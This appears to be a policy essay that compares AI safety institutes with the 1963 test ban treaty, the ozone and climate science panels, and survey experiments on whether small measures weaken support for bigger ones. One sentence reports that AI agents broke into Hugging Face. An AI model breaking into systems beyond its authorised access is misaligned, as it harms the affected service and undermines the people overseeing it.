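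Public attention to nuclear weapons probably fell much more than opinions about them changed. American surveys show that beliefs about nuclear war changed remarkably little in the four decades after Hiroshima. In early 1963 people in Britain favoured abolishing nuclear weapons by nine to one, though CND never persuaded most of them that Britain should disarm alone. A campaigner who looked only at polls on abolition might therefore have missed the decline in attention.

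### Why the end of fallout mattered

Fallout gave people a personal reason to care about weapons policy. A parent who thought a nuclear war unlikely, or felt unable to prevent one, could still object to strontium-90 in a child's milk. SANE made good use of this in one of its best-known advertisements, which showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In Waging Nonviolence's *Mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017), Wittner said the movement grew in the late 1950s and early 1960s largely because of the hydrogen bomb tests.

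The treaty stopped the superpowers from adding to the fallout, but the weapons remained. The physicist Bernard Feld later called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". People who had joined the movement over contaminated milk had got most of what they wanted. Those who feared a war could see the superpowers cooperating on nuclear arms for the first time, and might reasonably expect more agreements. The campaigners who remained had to interest the public in missiles that, as the psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967, "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled".

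Boyer found a nearly direct statement of this effect in a 1963 manifesto by Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which became the leading radical student group of the decade. SDS wrote it soon after the governments announced the treaty, and cited the treaty as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. SDS concluded that officials would deal with the nuclear danger out of self-interest, and that radicals should concentrate on US actions in poorer countries. Critics of AI safety institutes fear that activists will reason the same way about AI.

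Some of those activists came straight from the anti-nuclear movement. Todd Gitlin helped lead a student peace group at Harvard and brought 5,000 students to Washington in February 1962 to protest against nuclear weapons. By 1963 he was president of SDS. Twenty years later he wrote that he had returned to the politics of his student days.

But SDS had other reasons for dropping the issue. Its members disliked SANE's reliance on famous names and contacts in government, and wanted to organise poor people in American cities. They found that these people cared much more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. The treaty made it easier for SDS to turn to other issues, but SDS might well have done so anyway.

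### Did the decline begin earlier?

In Britain, the movement probably began to decline before the treaty. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had its greatest political success in 1960, when the Labour Party voted for Britain to give up nuclear weapons. Labour reversed the decision a year later, and CND lost its most likely route to power. Its Easter march still drew about 150,000 people in 1962. But a Gallup poll six months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957. The treaty came several months after the poll, so it could not have caused that fall.

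SANE was also in trouble well before 1963. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused the group of letting communists infiltrate it. SANE responded by barring communists and expelling its main New York branch, and several directors resigned. One article from the reference publisher EBSCO describes a drastic fall in membership after the investigations. Another describes the treaty as having accelerated SANE's decline, which implies that the decline had already begun.

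The wider American movement was still growing, however. Student groups that had broken with SANE multiplied, and in 1961 a new organisation, Women Strike for Peace, brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that peace movements had been flourishing a year earlier. If he was right, the American movement survived the missile crisis but lost its energy during 1963. He blamed this decline on the end of the crisis, the treaty and signs of better relations with the Soviet Union.

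Those causes are hard to separate. The missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into negotiating more seriously, so it helped produce both the treaty and the relief that followed. Some people who relaxed in late 1963 would probably have done so without a treaty, because the two countries had come close to war and then backed away.

The other main explanation is Vietnam, which took activists and attention away from nuclear weapons. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament was the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In the 1969 poll in which 2% of Americans named nuclear war, 63% named Vietnam. But the United States did not greatly escalate the war until February 1965, and the Student Peace Union had disbanded in spring 1964. The war was already drawing some activists away by autumn 1963, when a student peace group at the University of Wisconsin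 dropped the nuclear issue to protest about Vietnam. Even so, the war better explains why the movement stayed small than why American activism fell so abruptly.

Boyer adds two slower influences. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, which gave the atom a friendlier image. Strategists taught that neither superpower would attack if the other could always destroy it in return, which made large arsenals seem less alarming. Both ideas became prominent in the later 1960s, so they too probably prolonged the decline instead of starting it. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner also mentions exhaustion after a decade of campaigning.

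The treaty therefore seems to have been one cause of the movement's decline, though other causes contributed a good deal. In Britain it probably sped up a decline that had already begun. It seems to have mattered more in the United States, where the Vietnam War then kept people's attention away from nuclear weapons.

The treaty may have mattered less than the end of fallout. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, thought public opposition would force the United States to give up atmospheric tests within four years even without a treaty. If he was right, the movement would soon have lost its most persuasive issue anyway, without gaining a legal agreement.

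The decline was also reversible. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, new missiles and loose talk about fighting a nuclear war brought people back to the movement. CND's national membership rose from 4,287 in 1979 to 50,000 in 1982. By 1987 SANE had merged with the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, and the combined group had 170,000 members, according to *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*, an encyclopedia article. Fallout had not returned, so a movement could grow without visible physical harm if people thought war had become more likely. But the recovery took about 15 years, during which the superpowers built many of the weapons the movement had hoped to prevent.

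### What the treaty led to

Some supporters had expected the treaty to make further agreements easier. Before the Senate voted on it, the Federation of American Scientists urged its members, in a newsletter headed *Nuclear Test Ban Special*, to lobby for a large majority because this would help "future efforts". The governments also declared in the treaty's preamble that they sought to end all nuclear tests permanently and would keep negotiating to achieve this. But they set no deadline for ending all tests, whereas the ozone negotiators later designed their agreement to be tightened.

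The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later, in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in it not to acquire them, and countries with them promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Some documentary evidence links the two treaties. Kennedy had argued in 1963 that a test ban would help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the preamble of the 1968 treaty recalls the earlier promise to end all tests. An 18-nation committee in Geneva had discussed a test ban in 1962 and later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the committee existed before the 1963 treaty, and the superpowers had their own reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

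The United Nations General Assembly adopted the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, 33 years after the 1963 treaty. The preamble refers to the earlier treaty, which shows that diplomats remembered its promise, but not that the promise led to the later ban. By then the Cold War had ended, and a second mass movement had grown and faded. Peace Action credited 40 years of activism and immediately renewed its call to abolish nuclear weapons, so this partial success did not satisfy the group. The comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force because some countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

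Historians and arms-control specialists disagree about how much the 1963 treaty and its successors achieved. *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (Wittner, 2023) credits them with helping to curb the arms race and prevent nuclear war. Boyer is much less impressed. He cites a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who found that neither superpower had given up a weapons system during all the treaty-making except to replace it with a more modern one. The researcher quoted John Stuart Mill's view that a small remedy for a great evil "produces no result at all".

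Mill's remark is too harsh for this case, because ending most atmospheric tests protected people's health and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept some countries from building bombs. But the earliest agreements required little of the superpowers. They could accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty without destroying any warheads, while a complete test ban would have made it harder to develop new ones.

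The treaty could also have helped diplomacy while weakening the campaign. Wittner argues in OpEdNews that the arms control agreements of the late 1960s and early 1970s quieted activists' fears and contributed to the movement's decline. He also finds, according to the Wilson Center, that governments did more about arms control when the movement was strong. If protest was part of the reason, each agreement that calmed the public made the next ambitious one less likely. But international crises could also explain the correlation, since both governments and protesters respond to them.

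### How closely an AI safety institute resembles the treaty

The treaty drained support for the movement mainly by stopping fallout, but an institute's testing does not stop AI models from causing harm. The British institute had been open for more than two and a half years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in still alarmed legislators. AI campaigners can still point to incidents, while SANE had few to point to once the superpowers had moved their tests underground.

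An institute might remove visible harms indirectly, however. It tells developers about a model's faults before release, and the developers may fix them. If this led to fewer cyberattacks and embarrassing failures while companies continued to build more capable systems, the public could worry less as the larger danger grew. A law that required companies to prevent such incidents but put no limit on capabilities would resemble the treaty even more closely. This is a version of Mikhail Samin's worry about rules that deal with the wrong problem.

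Whether an institute publishes its findings also matters. The treaty made nuclear testing much harder for the public to notice, whereas an institute that publishes alarming results shows people dangers they would not otherwise see. An institute that shares its findings only with companies and security officials cannot do this, but it may still give the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. The American centre became more like this when officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

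An institute also doesn't give campaigners what they first asked for. SANE had campaigned for a test ban, so its members could reasonably feel they had won. ControlAI's supporters want a ban on superintelligence and are unlikely to see more testing of AI models as a victory. An institute probably gets too little public attention to produce relief like that of 1963, when the *New York Times* hailed the treaty in a front-page banner headline. An international agreement on AI incidents or safety standards, signed by the United States and China, would carry more risk of producing similar relief.

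The scientists who prepared the way for the treaty may be a better comparison for the institutes. In November 1957 President Eisenhower set up a committee of science advisers, which challenged the nuclear weapons establishment's claims that a test ban would be unworkable. In a review the following spring, the committee concluded that a system could successfully detect underground tests, and its advice was an important reason Eisenhower opened negotiations. That summer, experts from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, designed a network of 160 to 170 land-based monitoring posts, which they thought could detect 90% of underground explosions above five kilotons.

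This technical work helped make a complete ban achievable, and it did not lead the public to think the problem was solved. But the experts' report did not settle who would run the posts or when inspectors could enter a country. Five years later the governments were still arguing about inspections, and they left underground tests out of the treaty. Better instruments might have reduced the number of inspections the Americans needed, but Khrushchev would still have had to agree to let inspectors in.

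## Scientific bodies in the ozone and climate negotiations

The experts who designed a network for detecting nuclear tests in 1958 could not make governments build it. Two later groups of advisers, one studying the ozone layer and the other the climate, could also inform governments but not compel them, like most AI safety institutes. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to stop making the main chemicals that destroy it five years after their first ozone treaty, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions were still rising thirty years after the first climate treaty.

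### How the ozone treaty tightened

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy ozone. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) led the negotiations that followed, and in March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention. They promised to take "appropriate measures" and do research together, but set no limit on any chemical.

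Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had established the cause, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set the first binding limits. They tightened the limits in London in 1990.

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons (used to put out fires) |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit | No limit |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989; 20% below it from mid-1993; 50% below it from mid-1998 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1992 |
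| London, 1990 | 50% below the 1986 level from 1995; 85% below it from 1997; none from 2000 | 50% below the 1986 level from 1995; none from 2000, apart from essential uses |

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years. The London meeting also set end dates for two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

The Montreal negotiators expected the science to change, so they fixed dates for reconsidering the limits. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the treaty text with its later changes, requires governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, the governments convene panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The panels have a year to report. The governments then decide what to do, and the experts have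 no vote.

The voting rules made it easier to act on what the panels found. If governments could not all agree, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limit on a listed chemical, provided that the countries in that majority accounted for at least half of total consumption. The new limit then bound every member without ratification, including those that had voted against it. Adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The 50% cut due in 1998 would also go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it.

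The first panels reported in 1989. They warned that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep increasing even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. Their technical experts, many of whom worked for companies that used CFCs, thought substitutes could replace nearly all of these chemicals by 2000. Governments met in London in June 1990, the year they had set for the first review, and changed the 50% cut to a complete phase-out. In 1992 they brought the deadline for CFCs forward to 1996.

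Governments would probably have tightened the Montreal Protocol even without a scheduled review. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and in May 1989 many governments had declared that they wanted a phase-out by 2000. The review gave them an occasion to make the phase-out legally binding, using evidence they had commissioned.

### Why governments created the climate panel

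UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted to repeat the ozone success with climate. At a workshop in Villach, Austria, in 1985, scientists attending in a personal capacity predicted that the next century would bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. Tolba then wrote to the US secretary of state, urging the United States to act.

Shardul Agrawala, a former analyst for the climate panel, wrote the standard history of what happened next, published as two journal articles in 1998. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), the working paper behind them, describes how Tolba's letter divided the American government. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but suggested that governments first assess the disputed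 science together.

The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects that professional rivalry was also involved, because the department had tried to promote its own assessment at Villach with little success.

The agencies compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, adopted the idea in 1987 under strong American influence, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988. The decision came a year before the two events that some accounts credit for it, the hot American summer of 1988 and a conference in Toronto that June.

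Several historians think American officials wanted governments to control the advice. *Origin and Design* (2022) calls this a likely motive, especially where the advice might lead to decisions on cutting emissions. The United States chaired the panel's working group on policy responses, and reportedly used the position to argue that there was no need to hurry. Allan (2014), a review of research on climate governance, includes the view that the panel's purpose was to "reassert governmental control". Agrawala writes that American officials and the weather agency reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating the climate issue as he had the ozone issue. Historians have inferred most of this, but the Energy Department's objection shows that at least one agency distrusted scientists who did not answer to governments.

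Government control made the IPCC's advice harder to ignore. In 1986 UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions had appointed a more independent group of six advisers. One of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Governments hardly knew what it was doing, and it last met in 1990.

Bolin became the IPCC's first chairman. Government delegates to the IPCC approve each summary for policymakers line by line, which lets oil exporters and others weaken the wording. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended the first session, and 98 attended in 1995.

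### Two reports and two treaties

The IPCC's first report came out in 1990. Its scientific summary predicted that, without new policies, the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Delegates at the approval meeting were still arguing at four in the morning, and a British diplomat remembered them shouting at each other on the podium. That December the UN General Assembly accepted the report and opened negotiations on a climate convention.

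Hecht and Tirpak, two officials who worked on American climate policy at the time, describe these negotiations in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995). European governments wanted targets and dates for emissions, and the United States refused. In April 1992 the administration's own analysts found that existing programmes would bring the country within 1.5% to 6% of stabilising its emissions by 2000. Senior White House officials still refused to accept targets and dates, because they feared that economic growth or changes in fuel prices could push emissions up and force them to adopt expensive policies.

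Governments adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, according to Climate Policy Info Hub. Its objective was to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it did not require any government to cut emissions by a specific amount.

The IPCC's second report, in 1995, found that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on climate. The chief American negotiator, Timothy Wirth, said it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to a binding treaty. Two years later governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits for industrialised countries only. *From Science to Policy* puts the American target at 7% below 1990 emissions by 2008–2012 and calls the prospects for early Senate ratification dim. The United States never ratified the protocol.

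World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990, 24 billion in 1997 and 35 billion in 2012, when the Kyoto Protocol's first period ended. Stavins, Zou and colleagues (2014), in *International Cooperation*, a chapter of a later IPCC report, judge that the protocol had little effect on global emissions, partly because some countries stayed out and its limits covered only some of the world economy. Emissions might have risen further without it, but the world did not cut carbon dioxide emissions as it had cut those of CFCs.

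### Did a call for more study delay action?

American officials used assessment to put off decisions. Hecht and Tirpak write that some agencies supported an international assessment to "buy time", while others hoped it would build agreement as the ozone assessments had. Hecht was well placed to know, since Agrawala traces one early proposal for the panel to him and his colleagues.

In 1990 the White House proposed joint research to other governments while resisting targets. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Urge Joint Research on Global Warming* (1990) reported that it would propose an international research programme at a conference that April, where gaps in scientific knowledge would matter more than established findings. In his opening speech, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), the president presented the conference as a way to speed up the IPCC's work.

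A report by the Marshall Institute, a Washington research group, made a stronger case for waiting and was widely read in the White House. The institute argued that climate models were too inaccurate to justify any policy, and that better-funded modelling would provide answers within three to five years. Academic and government scientists criticised the report for its lack of peer review and its optimism.

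This evidence is clearer than that from the British exchanges about AI. British ministers mentioned their institute when people asked for binding rules, but nobody has shown that officials supported the institute in order to postpone such rules.

Still, the panel may not have caused the delay. Agrawala thinks the scientific case for acting on climate in 1985 was probably as strong as the case for acting on ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention. But several influential governments already wanted an ozone convention, and no similar group wanted one for climate. Most American agencies opposed a climate convention before anyone suggested the panel, so they would presumably have found another reason to wait.

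Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the convention talks, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have reached an agreement without the panel. He thought it had educated officials in many countries and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees, so he was not fully independent of it. But Hecht and Tirpak, who reported the wish to buy time, also conclude that the panel's scientific report started the convention process. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, credits scientists with starting the policy debate.

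The panel probably also helped keep attention on climate. Agrawala points out that political interest in biodiversity and desertification faded after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, although both subjects got their own conventions. Interest in climate lasted, which he credits partly to the IPCC's second report. The importance of fossil fuels to most economies may explain some of the difference.

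Officials who wanted to delay therefore gained a few years, and those who wanted a treaty got a weak one that might otherwise have taken longer. The delay may have been harmful. The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) claims that the world could have kept warming below 1.5 degrees if it had frozen carbon emissions at the end of the 1980s and cut them by 20% by 2005. The Toronto conference had asked for a cut of that size, but there is little reason to think the United States would have accepted it without the panel.

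### Why ozone was easier

Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that ozone eventually became political, but "climate change was born in politics". Several differences between the two cases help explain why.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available or close for most uses by 1990 | Expensive or undeveloped for many uses |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Coal, oil and gas producers in many countries |
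| Industry | Major groups had dropped their opposition | The American fossil-fuel lobby opposed any binding agreement |
| After the experts reported | Governments could vote for tighter limits that bound all members | New limits bound only the countries that ratified them |

American estimates of the cost of acting on climate varied widely. White House economists thought switching to cleaner energy could cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost. A politician who wanted to wait could rely on the higher estimates. The ozone panels had done more to settle such questions, because engineers from the affected industries told governments which substitutes would work. The IPCC's early reports on impacts and policy were much weaker than its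 reports on the science.

The 1992 climate convention required governments to review the adequacy of their commitments at their first meeting, in 1995, and again by the end of 1998. The first review led directly to the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol, so a fixed date helped even in these harder conditions. But each country could decline to ratify the protocol, as the United States did, and the second review ended without agreement.

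The experts did not always work to the negotiators' timetable either. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who had succeeded Ripert, complained that the panel had postponed a workshop on the convention's objective from April to October, so the negotiators would have to meet in August without it. He accused the panel of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome" for helping to create the convention and then not feeding it. Officers of the two bodies had already been meeting regularly since November 1993. Agrawala thinks the complaint may have been one reason the panel later added shorter, faster reports on questions that mattered to the negotiators.

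Agrawala concludes that powerful governments and industries influenced the two outcomes more than the quality of the assessments did. The US government's response to its own analysts in 1992 supports this conclusion. The review rules still mattered for ozone because they let governments act quickly on their agreement, but the rules could not have created that agreement.

### Measures that create their own supporters

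Jonas Meckling and other political scientists who study climate policy have a theory, called policy sequencing, of when small measures lead to larger ones. Early measures help if they create groups with an interest in stricter ones. A subsidy for solar panels, for example, creates manufacturers and installers who will lobby for further support. It can also make the panels cheaper, which weakens opposition to limits on coal.

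The ozone treaty fits this theory well. The 1987 limits created a market for substitutes, and a stricter treaty with more members would enlarge it. In 1990 two of President Bush's senior advisers opposed a fund to help poorer countries give up CFCs because they feared it would set a precedent. Talks on amending the treaty nearly collapsed. Hecht and Tirpak report that Bush changed his mind after direct appeals from the head of the EPA and the chief executives of important companies. They do not explain why the executives intervened, but companies with substitutes to sell would have gained from the fund.

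The climate convention set no limits, so it gave companies little reason to want strict ones. Some businesses preferred to write their own rules. The scholar Melissa Aronczyk told The Intercept (2022) that companies had prepared a voluntary charter before an international environmental conference. In her view, the charter would hardly have changed how they did business, but it helped them stave off binding laws. Critics of AI companies' scaling policies had a similar fear in 2023.

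Success on one issue can also affect the next. The ozone negotiations strengthened American environmental groups and led the EPA and the State Department to work together, both of which later helped the climate talks. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda* also lists the ozone agreement among the events that drew international attention to climate. But opponents had learned from the ozone agreement too, as their worries about Tolba and the fund show.

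AI testing could create similar supporters, though not necessarily for a pause. Firms that audit AI models would gain from a law requiring audits. They might also gain from a conditional pause, because developers would need tests to show they could safely continue. A permanent ban would leave auditors with fewer new models to examine. Makers of chip-tracking equipment would have more to gain from an enforced ban.

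### Setting a date for the decision

The ozone treaty's most useful lesson for designing an AI safety institute is to set in advance a deadline for the government to decide how to respond to the institute's findings. When Britain's institute publishes an alarming report, ministers have no deadline to respond. Parliament could require a vote within three months of each annual assessment on whether to restrict AI development. It could also follow the Montreal negotiators and have a planned restriction take effect unless legislators vote to stop it.

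The ozone experts' findings led to a meeting of governments but didn't automatically trigger cuts. This may have protected the experts from the pressure Holden Karnofsky felt at Anthropic, where a finding could itself force the company to pause. Institute staff could report more freely if other people had to decide how to respond to their findings.

Cheaper substitutes, fewer producers and a less hostile industry also favoured an ozone agreement, so we cannot tell from only two cases how much the scheduled decision contributed. The climate reviews suggest that scheduling a decision can help when enough governments are willing to act, as in 1995, but achieves little when they are not, as in 1998. Like the CFC industry, AI has few leading producers, but a halt would probably cost them far more than giving up CFCs cost DuPont. A scheduled vote would make it harder for governments to avoid the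 question of a pause, but they could still vote against one.

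## Experiments on whether a small measure weakens support for a large one

Survey experiments can test whether a small measure affects public support for a larger one, though they can't show whether governments would have acted sooner on climate change without the expert panel. Most of these experiments are about climate policy, and the larger measure is usually a carbon tax. Nobody seems to have published one in which people learn about an AI safety institute or an AI safety law and then say what they think of a pause. The closest evidence comes from the climate experiments and a few on AI that asked somewhat different questions.

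### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

In 2019 a team from Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities reported six experiments. Most of them involved a "green nudge", a rule that puts households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. The larger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, most people decided on one measure before they heard about the other. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge, and anyone who chose both counted as supporting the tax.

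| Experiment | People compared | Backed the tax when it came alone or first | Backed it when a nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, again stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with a nudge about retirement saving | 400 | 44% | 44% |
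| Tax first or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Tax first or nudge first, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Three of these drops, of eight to ten points, could be chance if we looked at each alone. But support fell every time the nudge dealt with climate, and the pooled effect was 0.30 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

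People gave up the tax when a cheaper policy seemed to deal with the same problem. They were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once, since the retirement nudge made no difference to support for the tax. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86%. The result for the public policy graduates is the most relevant to legislators, because more than half of these graduates had held jobs that involved public policy. They were no less susceptible to the effect than the general public.

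In the final experiment, two kinds of information also removed the effect. Support for the tax was 72% when people learned that the nudge would do little because most emissions came from other sources, and 73% when they learned that the revenue could be used to lower other taxes. Even after hearing how little the nudge would achieve, 79% supported it.

This suggests that a campaigner can praise an AI safety institute without losing support for a pause, as long as she also explains that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model. A minister who mentions only that the institute is the best funded in the world leaves out this important limit. But the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers paid most participants 50 cents each. Participants also heard the correction just before they decided, whereas voters may hear about an institute in one year and a pause in another.

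### Feeling that enough has been done

Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, studied a different small measure, saving energy at home. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed 12,000 people there, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked the energy-saving actions they had taken. The rest either read about it without a checklist or read nothing.

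People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). This could mean that their support was 13 percentage points lower than the other group's, or that it was lower by 13% of the other group's support. If half of the other group backed the tax, support among the checklist group would be 37% in the first case and about 43% in the second.

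In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel attributes the effect to people coming to think they had made sufficient progress, and his follow-up surveys fit this explanation. A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect. When he surveyed about 200 people a second time, now with the checklist, those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. People who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were also 15% less likely to support the tax, and this effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. That should worry campaigners, who recruit from this group, although Werfel warned against applying his results to committed activists.

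If people react to AI policy in the same way, an institute will reduce support for a pause only among those who have heard of the institute and think it is making real progress. Ministers' boasts about the institute would then reduce support more than its testing would.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, tried the checklist in the United States and found a weaker effect. Their first study had 3,182 participants after they removed careless and suspicious responses. Some participants ticked off 13 common ways to save energy, others did this and also wrote a sentence or two connecting these actions to their values, and the rest did neither. Half of each group then read that a carbon tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, while the other half read that industries would have to pay it.

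The checklist alone lowered support for the tax by 0.16 standard deviations when individuals had to pay. People who had filled it in were more likely to think the tax was unfair because they already did a lot. When industry had to pay, the checklist made no detectable difference. Support was 0.98 standard deviations higher for the tax on industry than for the tax on individuals, a far larger effect than the checklist's. More than 85% of participants thought that both government policy and lifestyle changes were necessary, whether or not they had filled in the checklist.

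In a second study of 1,599 people, Sparkman and colleagues used only the version in which individuals paid. About 50% of the comparison group supported the tax, against 45% of those who filled in the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who filled in the checklist and also wrote about their values, their identity and how others should behave, 57% supported it. Across both studies, the checklist alone lowered support by 0.12 standard deviations, less than half the effect of the green nudge.

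Other results are mixed too. In Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, an experiment on 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of national climate policy. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, asked some of 125 American volunteers to take up a new green habit for three weeks. This had little direct effect on their support for climate policy, but it made them more likely to contact their senator. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a measure can affect how many people campaign even if it barely changes their opinions. Raimi (2022) reviews this research and concludes that crowding out is often small and can be avoided.

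Most people would see a pause as a burden mainly on AI companies, so the American results suggest that a small measure would weaken support for a pause less than support for a tax on households. That might not hold if people thought a pause would deprive them of a cure or a useful product.

### When companies act first

In the household studies, people thought about their own efforts, which gave them no reason to excuse industry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) instead told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to ask for strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

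This is the best experimental evidence that company promises can reassure people who might otherwise demand laws, as critics of scaling policies feared in 2023. It also shows that activists can be reassured in this way. The condition about membership matters for AI because some large companies stayed out of the White House accord, and an accord that every company signed might weaken support for a ban more.

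The evidence here is mixed. In another American experiment, people read about private companies' efforts on climate change. Some indirect effects raised support for government policy and others lowered it, and they roughly cancelled out.

An institute differs from a household's efforts and a company's promise because the government runs it. People might take it as a sign that the government has the problem under control, or that the problem is serious enough for the government to hire people to work on it. None of the climate experiments can show which interpretation is more common.

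### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best-known experiments on AI tested the reverse question: whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as some critics complain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, run in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A comparison group read none.

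The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for testing many hypotheses. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones whatever they had read.

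The general claim in the title of the commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* may well be true, but it does not follow that support for AI policies works the same way. Someone who reads about deepfakes can come to worry more about every AI risk and still think that a testing institute is enough. Hoes and Gilardi asked about risks, and the results they report do not cover support for any law or institution.

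The researchers have published their data, so anyone could test whether news about present harms makes people less worried about extinction. The test would compare the group that read only about present harms with the group that read nothing. The article concentrates on the opposite effect.

An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is more relevant to AI safety institutes because it varied whether safeguards existed. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel or perceive things. Some read that there were safeguards, some that there were none, and some read nothing about safeguards. They then rated their support for the project. What they had read had a large effect, accounting for about 12% of the variation in their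 ratings.

So people take safeguards into account when they judge whether an AI project should go ahead. If they see an institute as a safeguard, it could affect their view of a pause. But the experiment was about the treatment of an AI that might suffer, and a company's own safeguards are different from a government's tests.

### Whether a bolder demand helps a modest one

Two groups of researchers have measured the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. In experiments on animal rights and climate change published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate one in the same movement, because the moderates seemed less extreme beside it. In 2024, Markus Ostarek and co-authors reported a similar pattern in Britain. They surveyed the same people before and after Just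 Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study was not randomised, so something else could have caused both changes.

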